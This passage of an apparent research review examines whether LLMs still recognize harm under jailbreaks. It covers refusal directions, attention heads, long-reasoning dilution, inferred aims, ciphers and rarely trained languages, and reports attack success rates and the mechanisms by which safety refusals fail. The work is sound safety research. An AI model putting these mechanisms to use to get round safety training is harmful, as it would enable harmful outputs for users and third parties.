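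These figures can't show how much of the harm signal was left without a measurement for harmless prompts. If harmless prompts produced an activation of 0.004 in Llama-3-8B, the part due to harm would have fallen from 0.0046 to 0.0022, a loss of more than half. Averaging absolute values also hides whether heads cancel each other out. Four heads with activations of 2, 2, 1 and 1 have the same absolute average as four with 2, −2, 1 and −1, but the first set sums to 6 along the refusal direction and the second sums to zero. The researchers found that jailbreaks produced strongly positive activations in some heads and strongly negative ones in others, so the absolute average could stay high even if the overall signal had collapsed.

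Suppressing the persistent heads removed only 14% of the remaining activation in Llama-3-8B, 18% in Llama-2-7B and 15% in the 70B model. Most of that activation must come from elsewhere, perhaps the stable heads or the MLPs. Yin and colleagues also do not compare these heads with random ones here, so changing any 17 to 19 heads might have had a similar effect.

All of these measurements use a refusal direction, so the surviving signal could be a weakened push towards refusal, and the measurements could overstate or understate the model's recognition of harm. Pooling the attacks adds uncertainty, because an average would hide differences like the one between role-play and PAIR in *HARC*.

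### Harm or attack style

The persistent heads respond more strongly to a jailbreak than to the same harmful request on its own, and the extra response comes from the wrapper. They may therefore be detecting the style of an attack, such as an insistent tone or talk of having no restrictions. Models evidently have this kind of information, since Farzam and colleagues detected jailbreaks with 74% to 94% accuracy across eight models using only the part of the hidden state trained to represent framing. However, that part also contained some information about the goal.

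Harmless requests in the same wrappers would test this, and the stable heads need the same test.

*From Detection to Refusal* compared its detection heads' average contribution to refusal on harmful requests and on harmless ones from OR-Bench that sound dangerous. The averages were 0.065 for harmful requests and 0.017 for harmless ones in Llama-2-7B, and 0.276 and 0.082 in Qwen3-4B. These heads therefore respond to more than alarming vocabulary, but none of the harmless prompts had a jailbreak wrapper.

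Failed jailbreaks would be an equally useful comparison. Yin and colleagues discarded more than 95% of their attempts, most of them presumably because the model still refused. If the early heads were just as suppressed in those failures, their suppression could not explain why the other jailbreaks succeeded. Finding suppression only when the model complied would greatly strengthen the case that real attacks work by suppressing these heads.

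### Different tests, different heads

Another study suggests that middle-layer heads are not generally resistant to attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each head's output extends along the refusal direction, without tracing the direction back through earlier layers. In Llama-2-7B, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and the combined score of the top eight fell consistently under jailbreaks. Attacks also differed in which heads they affected. One attack almost eliminated the contribution of a head in layer 12 while increasing that of a head in layer 16.

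Part of the disagreement with Yin and colleagues arises because they stopped at layer 14 in this model, so they could not have classified any of the heads in layer 16. The way each group selected heads also contributes. Heads chosen for high scores on plain harmful requests are likely to score lower once the prompt changes, whereas Yin and colleagues counted a head as persistent only if it scored higher under attack.

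The type of intervention can also determine which heads appear important. *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for safety heads in four models, once by setting heads' outputs to zero and once by replacing them with other activations. The two searches found mostly different heads. Across all four models, about 30% of heads seemed to be involved in safety, far more than the 21 suppressed heads in Llama-3-8B would suggest.

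In the same experiments, one reply showed a sign that the model still recognized harm. After the researchers altered 320 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model responded to a request about identity theft by warning that this was a serious crime and then answering in full. The warning may have been a stock phrase from training, but information about the harm evidently still influenced the reply even though it no longer kept the model from answering.

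## Nested tasks and long reasoning

Some of the strongest signs that a model can fail to recognize harm come from nested tasks. The nested-task attack ReNeLLM had the lowest perception scores in Weng and colleagues' comparison, and He and colleagues' probes classified its prompts as safe in every layer of Llama-2 7B. A popular explanation is cognitive load, the idea that a demanding task leaves a model too little processing for safety. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi, 2024) based this hypothesis on an analogy with the limited working memory of humans.

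The analogy is loose, because a puzzle can't use up processing that the model would otherwise have spent on safety. Each token passes through the same layers whether the task is easy or hard. But a demanding prompt can differ from a plain request in three ways. It is usually longer, so the request competes with more tokens for attention. The latest hidden states may represent a puzzle instead of the request. Sometimes the prompt leaves the harmful aim unstated, and the model has to infer it. Each of these can occur without the others, and their effects seem to be very different.

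### Length and the share of attention

The effect of length follows from the softmax. Suppose a prompt has ten request tokens with an attention score of 2 and n other tokens with a score of 0. Since e^0 = 1, the request's share of a head's attention is

share = 10e² / (10e² + n)

| Other tokens | Request's share | Request score needed to keep the share at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 4.3 |
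| 10,000 | 0.7% | 6.6 |

To keep the request's share constant, its score has to rise by log 10, or about 2.3, with each tenfold increase in length, and the formula does not automatically produce that rise.

Dilution is severe for heads that respond weakly to the request and mild for heads that pick it out strongly. If a head gives the request tokens a score of 8, their share of attention is 99.7% among 100 other tokens and still 75% among 10,000. Information about harm can also reach later tokens indirectly. Heads at tokens soon after the request can copy the information to those positions, and heads at much later tokens can read it from there without attending to the request.

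### Refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues argue that this kind of dilution weakens refusal. Their attack makes a model produce long harmless reasoning before it deals with the request. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 harmful requests with four commercial models from 2025. However, the attack prompts differ from plain requests in more than length, so the success rates don't show that length was responsible.

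A pilot study came closer to testing length by giving 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model complied with 27% when its reasoning was cut to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the length. Longer reasoning isn't the same as a higher effort setting. With GPT-5-mini, the full attack succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of 50 requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, a difference of at most four replies.

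For the internal analysis, Zhao and colleagues used the refusal direction that they had already shown to control refusal in Qwen3-14B. They put the same puzzle before harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests in a simple role-play template. The model's reasoning about the puzzle was 47,000 tokens long, and they cut text from the middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. They then measured what they call the refusal component, which is the projection of the last token's hidden state onto the refusal direction.

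The component was close to zero until about layer 15 of 40. In later layers, it fell for both kinds of harmful request as the reasoning grew longer, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend, less clearly, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

This result is fairly well controlled. Cutting from the middle keeps the end of the reasoning the same at every length, so differences in the final words can't explain the fall. Unlike cosine similarity, a projection also doesn't shrink just because the hidden state has a larger norm. But the researchers measured the refusal component at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had written anything about the request. The component may be low there because the model is still working on the puzzle, and it could recover once the model turns to the request.

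The analysis also measures only refusal, not recognition of harm. The harmfulness direction could have stayed at full strength, since in Weng and colleagues' tests harm remained decodable throughout the reasoning even while refusal writing was weak. Repeating the experiment with a harmfulness direction would show which of the two signals long reasoning dilutes.

### What the attention ratio shows

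Zhao and colleagues also compared attention on the request with attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt. The ratio of the first to the second fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, mostly in layers 15 to 35. They take this as support for dilution, but dilution alone would leave the ratio unchanged. If the request has 4% of a head's attention and the puzzle 20%, and extra reasoning halves both, the ratio stays at 0.2.

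The fall must therefore have another cause. As the reasoning continues, the model's queries seem to match the puzzle's text increasingly well relative to the request. This distraction is small, equivalent to lowering every request token's score by about 0.18 relative to the puzzle's tokens. Quadrupling the length could by itself cut the request's share of attention to as little as a quarter of what it was, without changing the ratio.

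To test whether these attention heads matter for refusal, the researchers selected the 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. Switching off six of them lowered the refusal component more than switching off six random heads did, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers. The selected heads evidently help produce the refusal signal, but the experiment doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusal through them, because switching off a head removes everything it copies and the researchers measured the refusal component instead of the model's replies. A more direct test would raise these heads' attention to the request during long reasoning and check whether refusals return.

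### Stated and inferred aims

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether length alone defeats refusal in 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They placed 100 harmful aims from AdvBench in long, unrelated text from books. Each aim either appeared in full at one point or had to be pieced together from partial statements. If length were enough to defeat refusal, models should fail even when the aim appeared in full. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question.

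| Harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Inferred by combining two statements | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Inferred by following a chain of statements | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Inferred with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The figures are average shares of safe replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5, which meant the reply fulfilled the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. "Safe" replies therefore include partial and irrelevant answers as well as refusals.

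Having to infer the aim lowered the score by 40 to 48 points even without added text, whereas adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by only five points when the aim was stated outright. Added text made inferred aims more dangerous, but most of the extra loss had appeared by 16,000 tokens, and extending the text to 64,000 made little further difference.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With stated aims, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% safe to 55% at 64,000 tokens, so length alone can be a serious problem for some models. GPT-5.2 was still safe on 75% to 82% of inferred aims at that length. In the hardest condition, Qwen3-Next rose from 29% to 64% safe as the text grew, possibly because it missed some of the pieces.

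Fu and colleagues checked whether the model had trouble reconstructing the aim by substituting harmless aims from similar fields. GPT-OSS-20B pieced these together correctly 95% to 100% of the time at every length, but when the corresponding aims were harmful, as few as 40% of its replies were safe. Trouble reconstructing the aim is therefore unlikely to explain the unsafe replies. However, when a harmless aim was stated in full, the model identified it only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. If it missed stated harmful aims as often, some of the 99% of replies that were safe in that condition were oversights rather than refusals.

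### Whether models recognize an inferred aim

These results are based on the models' replies, so a model might have recognized the inferred harm and answered anyway. Its written reasoning gives some indication of whether it did. Fu and colleagues sorted 900 GPT-OSS-20B replies to requests whose aim had to be inferred from 16,000 tokens of text.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not identify the harm | Warned but complied |
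|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, nearly four fifths of the unsafe replies followed reasoning in which the model combined the pieces without identifying the result as harmful. This looks like a failure of recognition, which is much rarer in the evidence on role-play. But the reasoning at low effort averaged only 311 characters, which leaves little room for a remark about harm. Hidden states can also contain information that never appears in the text.

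The Claude 3.5 Haiku jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced provides internal evidence of a similar failure, since the model had not connected the dangerous object with the request for instructions. If inferred aims generally work this way, harm recognition fails because the model never forms the idea that would trigger its safety training. But this is a single case. A stronger test would probe a model just after it has worked out an aim, and compare harmful aims with harmless ones that need the same inference.

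Safety training helps only partly. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both always responded safely when the prompt stated its aim, but did so only 82% and 55% of the time when they had to infer it. They also wrongly refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

More reasoning made models safer in these experiments but less safe in Zhao and colleagues' pilot. For GPT-OSS-120B, raising the effort from low to high increased the share of safe replies from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. The extra reasoning was about the text that contained the harmful aim, whereas the hijacking attack fills the reasoning with harmless content. This difference doesn't explain the pilot's result, because the pilot had no puzzle, but a difference in training may. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi explain in *Where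 Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026) that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules before it answers, and that many open-weight reasoning models have had no documented training of that kind.

### When reasoning settles the outcome

Long reasoning can dilute a refusal only if the outcome is still undecided while the model reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and 1,946 prompts that ranged from borderline to clearly harmful. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate lines of reasoning and then gave five answers from each. The researchers scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

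Suppose one line of reasoning always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance. The scores for the prompt then have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the scores for each line of reasoning have a standard deviation of 0. In all four models, many prompts showed a similar drop in standard deviation once the line of reasoning was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation for a given line of reasoning was 0.003. In these cases, the reasoning almost completely determined an outcome that the prompt alone had left open.

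Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts per model where the reasoning decided the outcome and restarted the model after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a much larger model, the first sentence often determined the result. For the same request, two opening sentences that differed by only a few words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

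Other evidence suggests that the reasoning usually has little effect on whether the model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the hidden state of the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 across four open-weight models, two of which Yamaguchi and colleagues had also used. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. A classifier that used only the text of the first reasoning token performed close to chance.

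Ri and colleagues also cut lines of reasoning at different points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured the remaining variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight. This is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers agree. It averaged less than 0.2 in every model after the first fifth of the reasoning. If every cut gave the same split, fewer than about one answer in 19 would differ from the majority.

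The later text can make the outcome look less settled than it is. Between 15% and 34% of the lines of reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. For 71% to 92% of these switches, the researchers found no significant effect on the answers. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it never made a model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

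The two studies are compatible if the outcome is predictable for most prompts and depends on the reasoning for the rest. Ri and colleagues tested their probes on held-out prompts from the same datasets they used for training, so the probes may also have benefited from differences between datasets.

Neither study filled the reasoning with a long puzzle, but Ri and colleagues found something that affects how to read Zhao and colleagues' result. They measured how far apart the hidden states were for prompts that would end in refusal and prompts that would end in compliance:

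separation = (distance between the group averages)² / variation within the groups

In every model, the separation was high at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. A refusal signal measured partway through can therefore be low and still recover later. Zhao and colleagues took their readings at the end of the puzzle but before any reasoning about the request, so they may have measured the signal at such a low point.

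### A drop as the reasoning begins

Some studies have found sudden drops in the refusal signal, which gradual dilution wouldn't produce. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) with ordinary chat models from the same families. They computed refusal directions from the chat models and tracked the projection onto them token by token on plain harmful requests.

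The chat and reasoning models had fairly similar signals until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the signal stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. As a percentage of the signal's average size around that point, the gap widened by 189% in the 8B pair, 100% in the 14B pair and 20% in the 7B pair.

Part of this drop may be unrelated to safety. A chat model begins its refusal at that token, while these reasoning models nearly always begin with a word such as "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. Yang and colleagues found that support for refusal words fell in the late layers whether or not the model eventually refused. The 8B model's signal also dropped on harmless requests.

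Interventions at this token still had large effects. Forcing the reasoning to start with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 37% to 4% in the 8B model and from 49% to 20% in the 7B model. Adding the refusal direction at that token alone cut them to 7% and 15%. These results agree with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening sentence can decide the outcome. They show that the start of the reasoning is a good place to induce a refusal, but they don't show that a drop there caused the harmful answers.

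Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token to insert at the same point. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to plain requests to 2% in the 8B model and 5% in the 7B model, but GCG attacks still succeeded 25% and 16% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong jailbreaks act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful. If so, restoring the push towards refusal would come too late. The successful attacks might instead oppose refusal more strongly than the token promotes it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure the model's assessment of harmfulness during those attacks.

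### A drop as the reasoning ends

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a drop at the end of the reasoning rather than the start, in some of the same distilled models as well as others. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then collapsed over the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no collapse.

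The researchers interpret the high score before the drop as recognition of harm. They trained the probe on refused AdvBench requests and ordinary conversations, so it may respond to harmful subject matter as well as to refusal. If so, the score might fall at the end because template tokens carry less information about the subject. But the safer models also have template tokens at the end, and their scores did not collapse, so the tokens alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

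A few attention heads in the deeper layers pushed the score down at these tokens. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10% in the poorly aligned models. These heads suppress refusal, whereas dilution would weaken the refusal signal without anything counteracting it. The result therefore looks more like the competition between safety heads and continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found.

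The length of the reasoning still had some effect. When Yin, Leong and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often, as in Zhao and colleagues' pilot. Longer reasoning may give the suppressing heads more compliant text to copy from, in which case the content of the reasoning would matter more than its length.

The researchers also chose examples for further safety training by the size of the drop. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5% in the distilled 8B model and from 31% to 3% in the 7B model. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced them to 2.5% and 1%. The smaller set was nearly as effective, which is consistent with the models already recognizing harm and only needing to connect it to refusal.

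The drops at the start and end of reasoning needn't conflict. Yin, Leong and colleagues rescaled reasoning of different lengths to a common scale of 0 to 100, where a dip at a single token would hardly show. The two groups also used different directions. Both drops occur where the model moves from one kind of text to another, and neither study measured harmfulness separately from refusal at those points.

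### Harm signals during the answer

The information about harm could also fade once a model has begun to comply. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct harmful answers from other sources, one token at a time. Both models initially assigned such answers a very low probability, but that changed within two tokens. From the second token to the eighth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted the harmful text about as well as its base model, which had no safety training. The hidden states of harmful and harmless answers also became harder to separate as the answers got longer.

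Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models become less able to detect harm as they write more of it. This seems to contradict *HARC*, where the harmfulness and refusal signals were strong again during the first 32 tokens of the reply under PAIR and a role-play persona. The measures may explain the difference, because separability can fall while the average harm signal stays the same, if the answers in each group vary more as they get longer. For example, if the group averages stay 2 units apart while the standard deviation within each group grows from 1 to 2, the AUROC for normal distributions falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

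The researchers then fine-tuned the models to keep the two kinds of hidden state apart and to continue safely after a harmful opening. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG's success rate fell from 30% to under 1%, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary instructions. Models can evidently learn to switch to a safe response partway through a harmful one. But the training also taught them what to write after a harmful opening, so the improvement doesn't show that they had failed to stop because their recognition of harm faded.

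## Ciphers, encodings and rarely trained languages

Putting a request into a cipher or an unfamiliar language can change every word while keeping the request short and its aim fully stated. Such requests are the usual example of mismatched generalization, which could mean either that the model misses the harm or that it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse.

### Decoding comes first

A model that can't decode a text can't recognize the harm in it, but it can't give a useful answer either. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests with two well-known encodings and tested three open-weight models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. None of the models could decode the simpler letter substitution, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, couldn't decode the other encoding either.

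The two larger models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, could read the second encoding, but it did little to elicit harmful answers. Their replies averaged 0.139 and 0.112 on a scale from 0 (a refusal or harmless reply) to 1 (a fully harmful reply). Replies to plain English requests, the control in another of the researchers' tests, averaged 0.088 and 0.095. The low scores for encoded requests are hard to interpret because a model scores near zero whether it refuses a request or decodes it badly.

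*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for harmful intent perform close to chance on text a model can't decode. Once the model can decode the text, the probes perform almost as well as they do on plain text.

Models vary widely in their ability to handle ciphers. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2025), Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked four models to write common words in ten simple ciphers without reasoning first. Out of 300 answers, Llama-3.1-8B got 20 exactly right, Gemma-2-9B 53, Qwen3-8B 66 and GPT-5 299. The test measured writing ciphers, not reading them, but it suggests that an inability to decode won't protect a leading model. It also complicates research on internals, because the small open-weight models that researchers usually examine handle ciphers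 worst.

### While reading or while writing

If a model decodes a request while reading it, information about the harm can reach the end of the prompt in time to affect the first word of the reply. But even a model that can decode a long text may need more steps than a single pass through the layers allows. The hidden states at the end of the prompt might then represent little more than the presence of an encoded passage and an instruction to deal with it.

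In that case, the model can recognize the harm only as it writes out the decoded words, which its attention heads can then read as ordinary tokens. By that point it has already started to comply, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had in the jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced. A model that reasons before answering can write out the decoded request in its reasoning and assess it before it starts to comply.

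If the reply has to be encoded too, the decoded words may never appear as text, and recognition then depends on whether the hidden states contain the plain meaning. Gross and colleagues converted hidden states from intermediate layers into words, using only prompts the models had answered correctly. When a model translated from a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared at once, not letter by letter. When it wrote in a cipher, the English word usually appeared first, and the model broke it up and encoded it near the final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the word appeared around layers 22 to 24 and the encoded letters in the last two.

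A model can therefore represent the plain meaning internally even when its output is unreadable. This doesn't always happen. In one encoding, Gemma went straight to the encoded characters, with no sign of the English word. The experiment used only harmless words, such as "water" and "chair", so it doesn't show whether a harm signal forms along with the meaning.

There is very little direct evidence on whether models recognize harm in ciphers. Gross and colleagues describe the way models process ciphers internally as largely unstudied. To measure harm, He, Sel and colleagues trained probes on whole exchanges, with the request and the reply together. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the harm became detectable while the model was reading the request or while it was writing the reply.

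A model's behaviour could provide some clues. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) compares how well models decode harmless and harmful instructions:

gap = decoding performance on harmless text − decoding performance on harmful text

Decoding a harmful instruction isn't the same as carrying it out, so a positive gap could mean that the model reacts to harm as it decodes. It could also mean that harmful instructions contain rarer words, which are harder to decode. If the model stops partway through the decoded text, it probably recognized the harm while writing. If it refuses before the first decoded word, that would suggest it recognized the harm while reading, unless it also refuses harmless text in the same cipher.

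### Refusal in 23 languages

Researchers know much more about languages that are rare in training data. Like ciphers, these languages are partly readable to a model and were seldom covered in its safety training. Several studies use PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated into 13 other languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful requests in English, but with 57% to 83% in Yoruba.

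Refusal, the last step, seems to work much the same way across languages. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ablated a refusal direction computed from English prompts, models largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had the same effect. The researchers therefore attribute failures to refuse in other languages to an earlier step. They found that the models often separate harmful and harmless prompts poorly in languages other than English, which would leave the signal too weak to trigger refusal.

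Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, disagree. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages each made up more than 1% of the archive, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each made up less than 0.1%. The average refusal rate for harmful requests across Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.9% in the first group to 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the rarest. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the rarest group, so they were not responding at random.

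Aziz and colleagues then computed a single direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten common languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model seldom refused. Harmful prompts in rare languages usually still scored above harmless ones, but fewer reached the range where the models tend to refuse.

Adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals, though more of it had to be added for rarer languages. This fits a signal that is present but too weak. However, the direction may not represent harm alone. The researchers read it at the last token of the prompt, where hidden states tend to reflect refusal, and chose the layer at which removing it stopped the most refusals. Some of the signal that remains in rare languages could therefore be a tendency to refuse that is too weak to produce a refusal.

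### What a stronger signal repairs

Aziz and colleagues also built a repair that helps locate the failures. They trained a classifier on hidden states from the common languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the direction; otherwise, they removed it. The table gives averages over the six rarest languages. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of remaining failures.

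| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after | Not refused, labelled harmless | Not refused despite the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 48% | 26% | 26% |

In Gemma, adding the direction nearly always produced a refusal once the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful. In Qwen and Llama, about a quarter of all the harmful requests still got an answer even though the classifier had labelled them correctly and the direction had been added. A low score can't fully explain these answers. The column for requests labelled harmless may overstate failures of recognition, because the method removes the direction from these prompts, which makes refusal less likely.

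### The same test with harder prompts

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, so a probe can distinguish them from harmful ones by their form. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, by Balani and Panda, tests whether probes still separate the two when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. They trained probes only on English prompts and applied them to machine translations in nine languages, using AdvBench and Alpaca for the easy version and XSTest for the hard one. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

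| Language | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.42 for the three low-resource languages (Telugu, Swahili and Amharic) and by less than 0.04 for the high-resource ones. Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern, with its AUROC for Amharic falling to 0.547. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm deteriorates. They add that the success of Aziz and colleagues' repair doesn't contradict this, because a weak signal can still be useful once someone adjusts the threshold.

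Poor translation could produce the same drop. To test this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely the characters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, yet the drop was 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese.

This check can miss translation errors in XSTest, where a word with two meanings often makes a harmless prompt look harmful. If the software translates "kill" literally in a question about killing a computer process, the question may become alarming or meaningless in the new language. Translating it back gives "kill" again, so the prompt passes the check. Native speakers would have to check whether the harmless prompts stayed harmless.

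The easy and hard versions also differ in more than their harmless prompts. Their harmful prompts come from different collections, and the probe reads layer 13 in the easy version and layer 23 in the hard one. Balani and Panda didn't leave whole types of prompt out of training, so their probe's near-perfect score in English may rely partly on cues peculiar to XSTest. Tsatsos did leave types out and got lower scores on XSTest, although with base models. If Balani and Panda's probe learned such cues, losing them in translation could explain part of the drop.

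### Native speakers and rarer languages

For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues had native speakers correct translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language, using the formula that Chowdhury and colleagues used for role-play. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, less than 10% remained in every case except Swahili in Llama, where 27% remained.

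The native speakers also rewrote the requests to suit local culture, but this barely changed the result (28% for Swahili in Llama), so unfamiliar cultural references are unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. If none of the difference lies along a direction, scores along it should have an AUROC of about 0.5, yet they found AUROCs far above chance for Amharic and Swahili in models from the same families. They averaged their direction over ten languages, which may have removed features peculiar to English. Their prompts also contained the easy cues that Balani and Panda warn about. Running both measurements on Oppong and colleagues' prompts would show whether the choice of direction or the choice of prompts matters more.

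In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, checked the translations by hand, and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the harmful and harmless groups overlap.

| Language | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts | Harmful requests answered | Answered after adding the English refusal direction |
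|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 5% | not given |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 25% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

Belarusian is close to Russian, which may be why the model handled it much better than Tajik and Bashkir. In Tajik and Bashkir, the model still answered more than two fifths of the harmful requests after a strong push along the refusal direction. The direction is less dependable in these two languages, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B in Aziz and colleagues' repair. The separation score is weaker evidence that the model has lost information about harm. It depends on distances between prompts, so two groups can overlap by this measure and still be easy to separate along one direction.

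### Weak recognition or a weak link to refusal

Aziz and colleagues' findings suggest that the model still recognizes harm but that this recognition doesn't lead it to refuse, while Balani and Panda's suggest that recognition weakens. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so their results can be compared. The refusal rates below are for the same 572 harmful requests in PolyRefuse. The English, Spanish and Arabic rates come from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who used a different automated judge from Aziz and colleagues.

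| Language | AUROC, easy version | AUROC, hard version | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 90% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 91% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 84% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 23% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 4% |

The hard version tracks the refusal rate far more closely than the easy version does. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals distinguished the two no better than the probe did. Results from five languages can't show that weak recognition causes the failure to refuse harmful prompts, since a lack of training data could cause both. But weakened recognition looks like a large part of the problem for this model.

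Qwen may barely understand Amharic, in which case its failures in the language would be the same kind as failures on an unreadable cipher. It scored 26% in Amharic on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. But the test may underestimate how well a model understands a language. Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili, yet it refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests and 1% of harmless ones.

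Gemma best supports Aziz and colleagues' account. It distinguished harmful from harmless prompts fairly well in most of the rare languages, and strengthening the signal fixed most of its failures. Balani and Panda did not test Gemma, so its recognition might look worse on harder prompts. The evidence so far suggests that a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing explains failures in languages a model handles reasonably well, and that weakened recognition matters more the less well it handles the language.

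A model that doesn't refuse also doesn't necessarily give a harmful answer. When Orgad and colleagues translated requests into Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the replies averaged only 0.08 to 0.11 on their harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Adding an English role-play instruction raised the averages to between 0.14 and 0.31. Evidently the models could understand some of these requests well enough to give more harmful answers than they gave after translation alone.

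### How far languages stand in for ciphers

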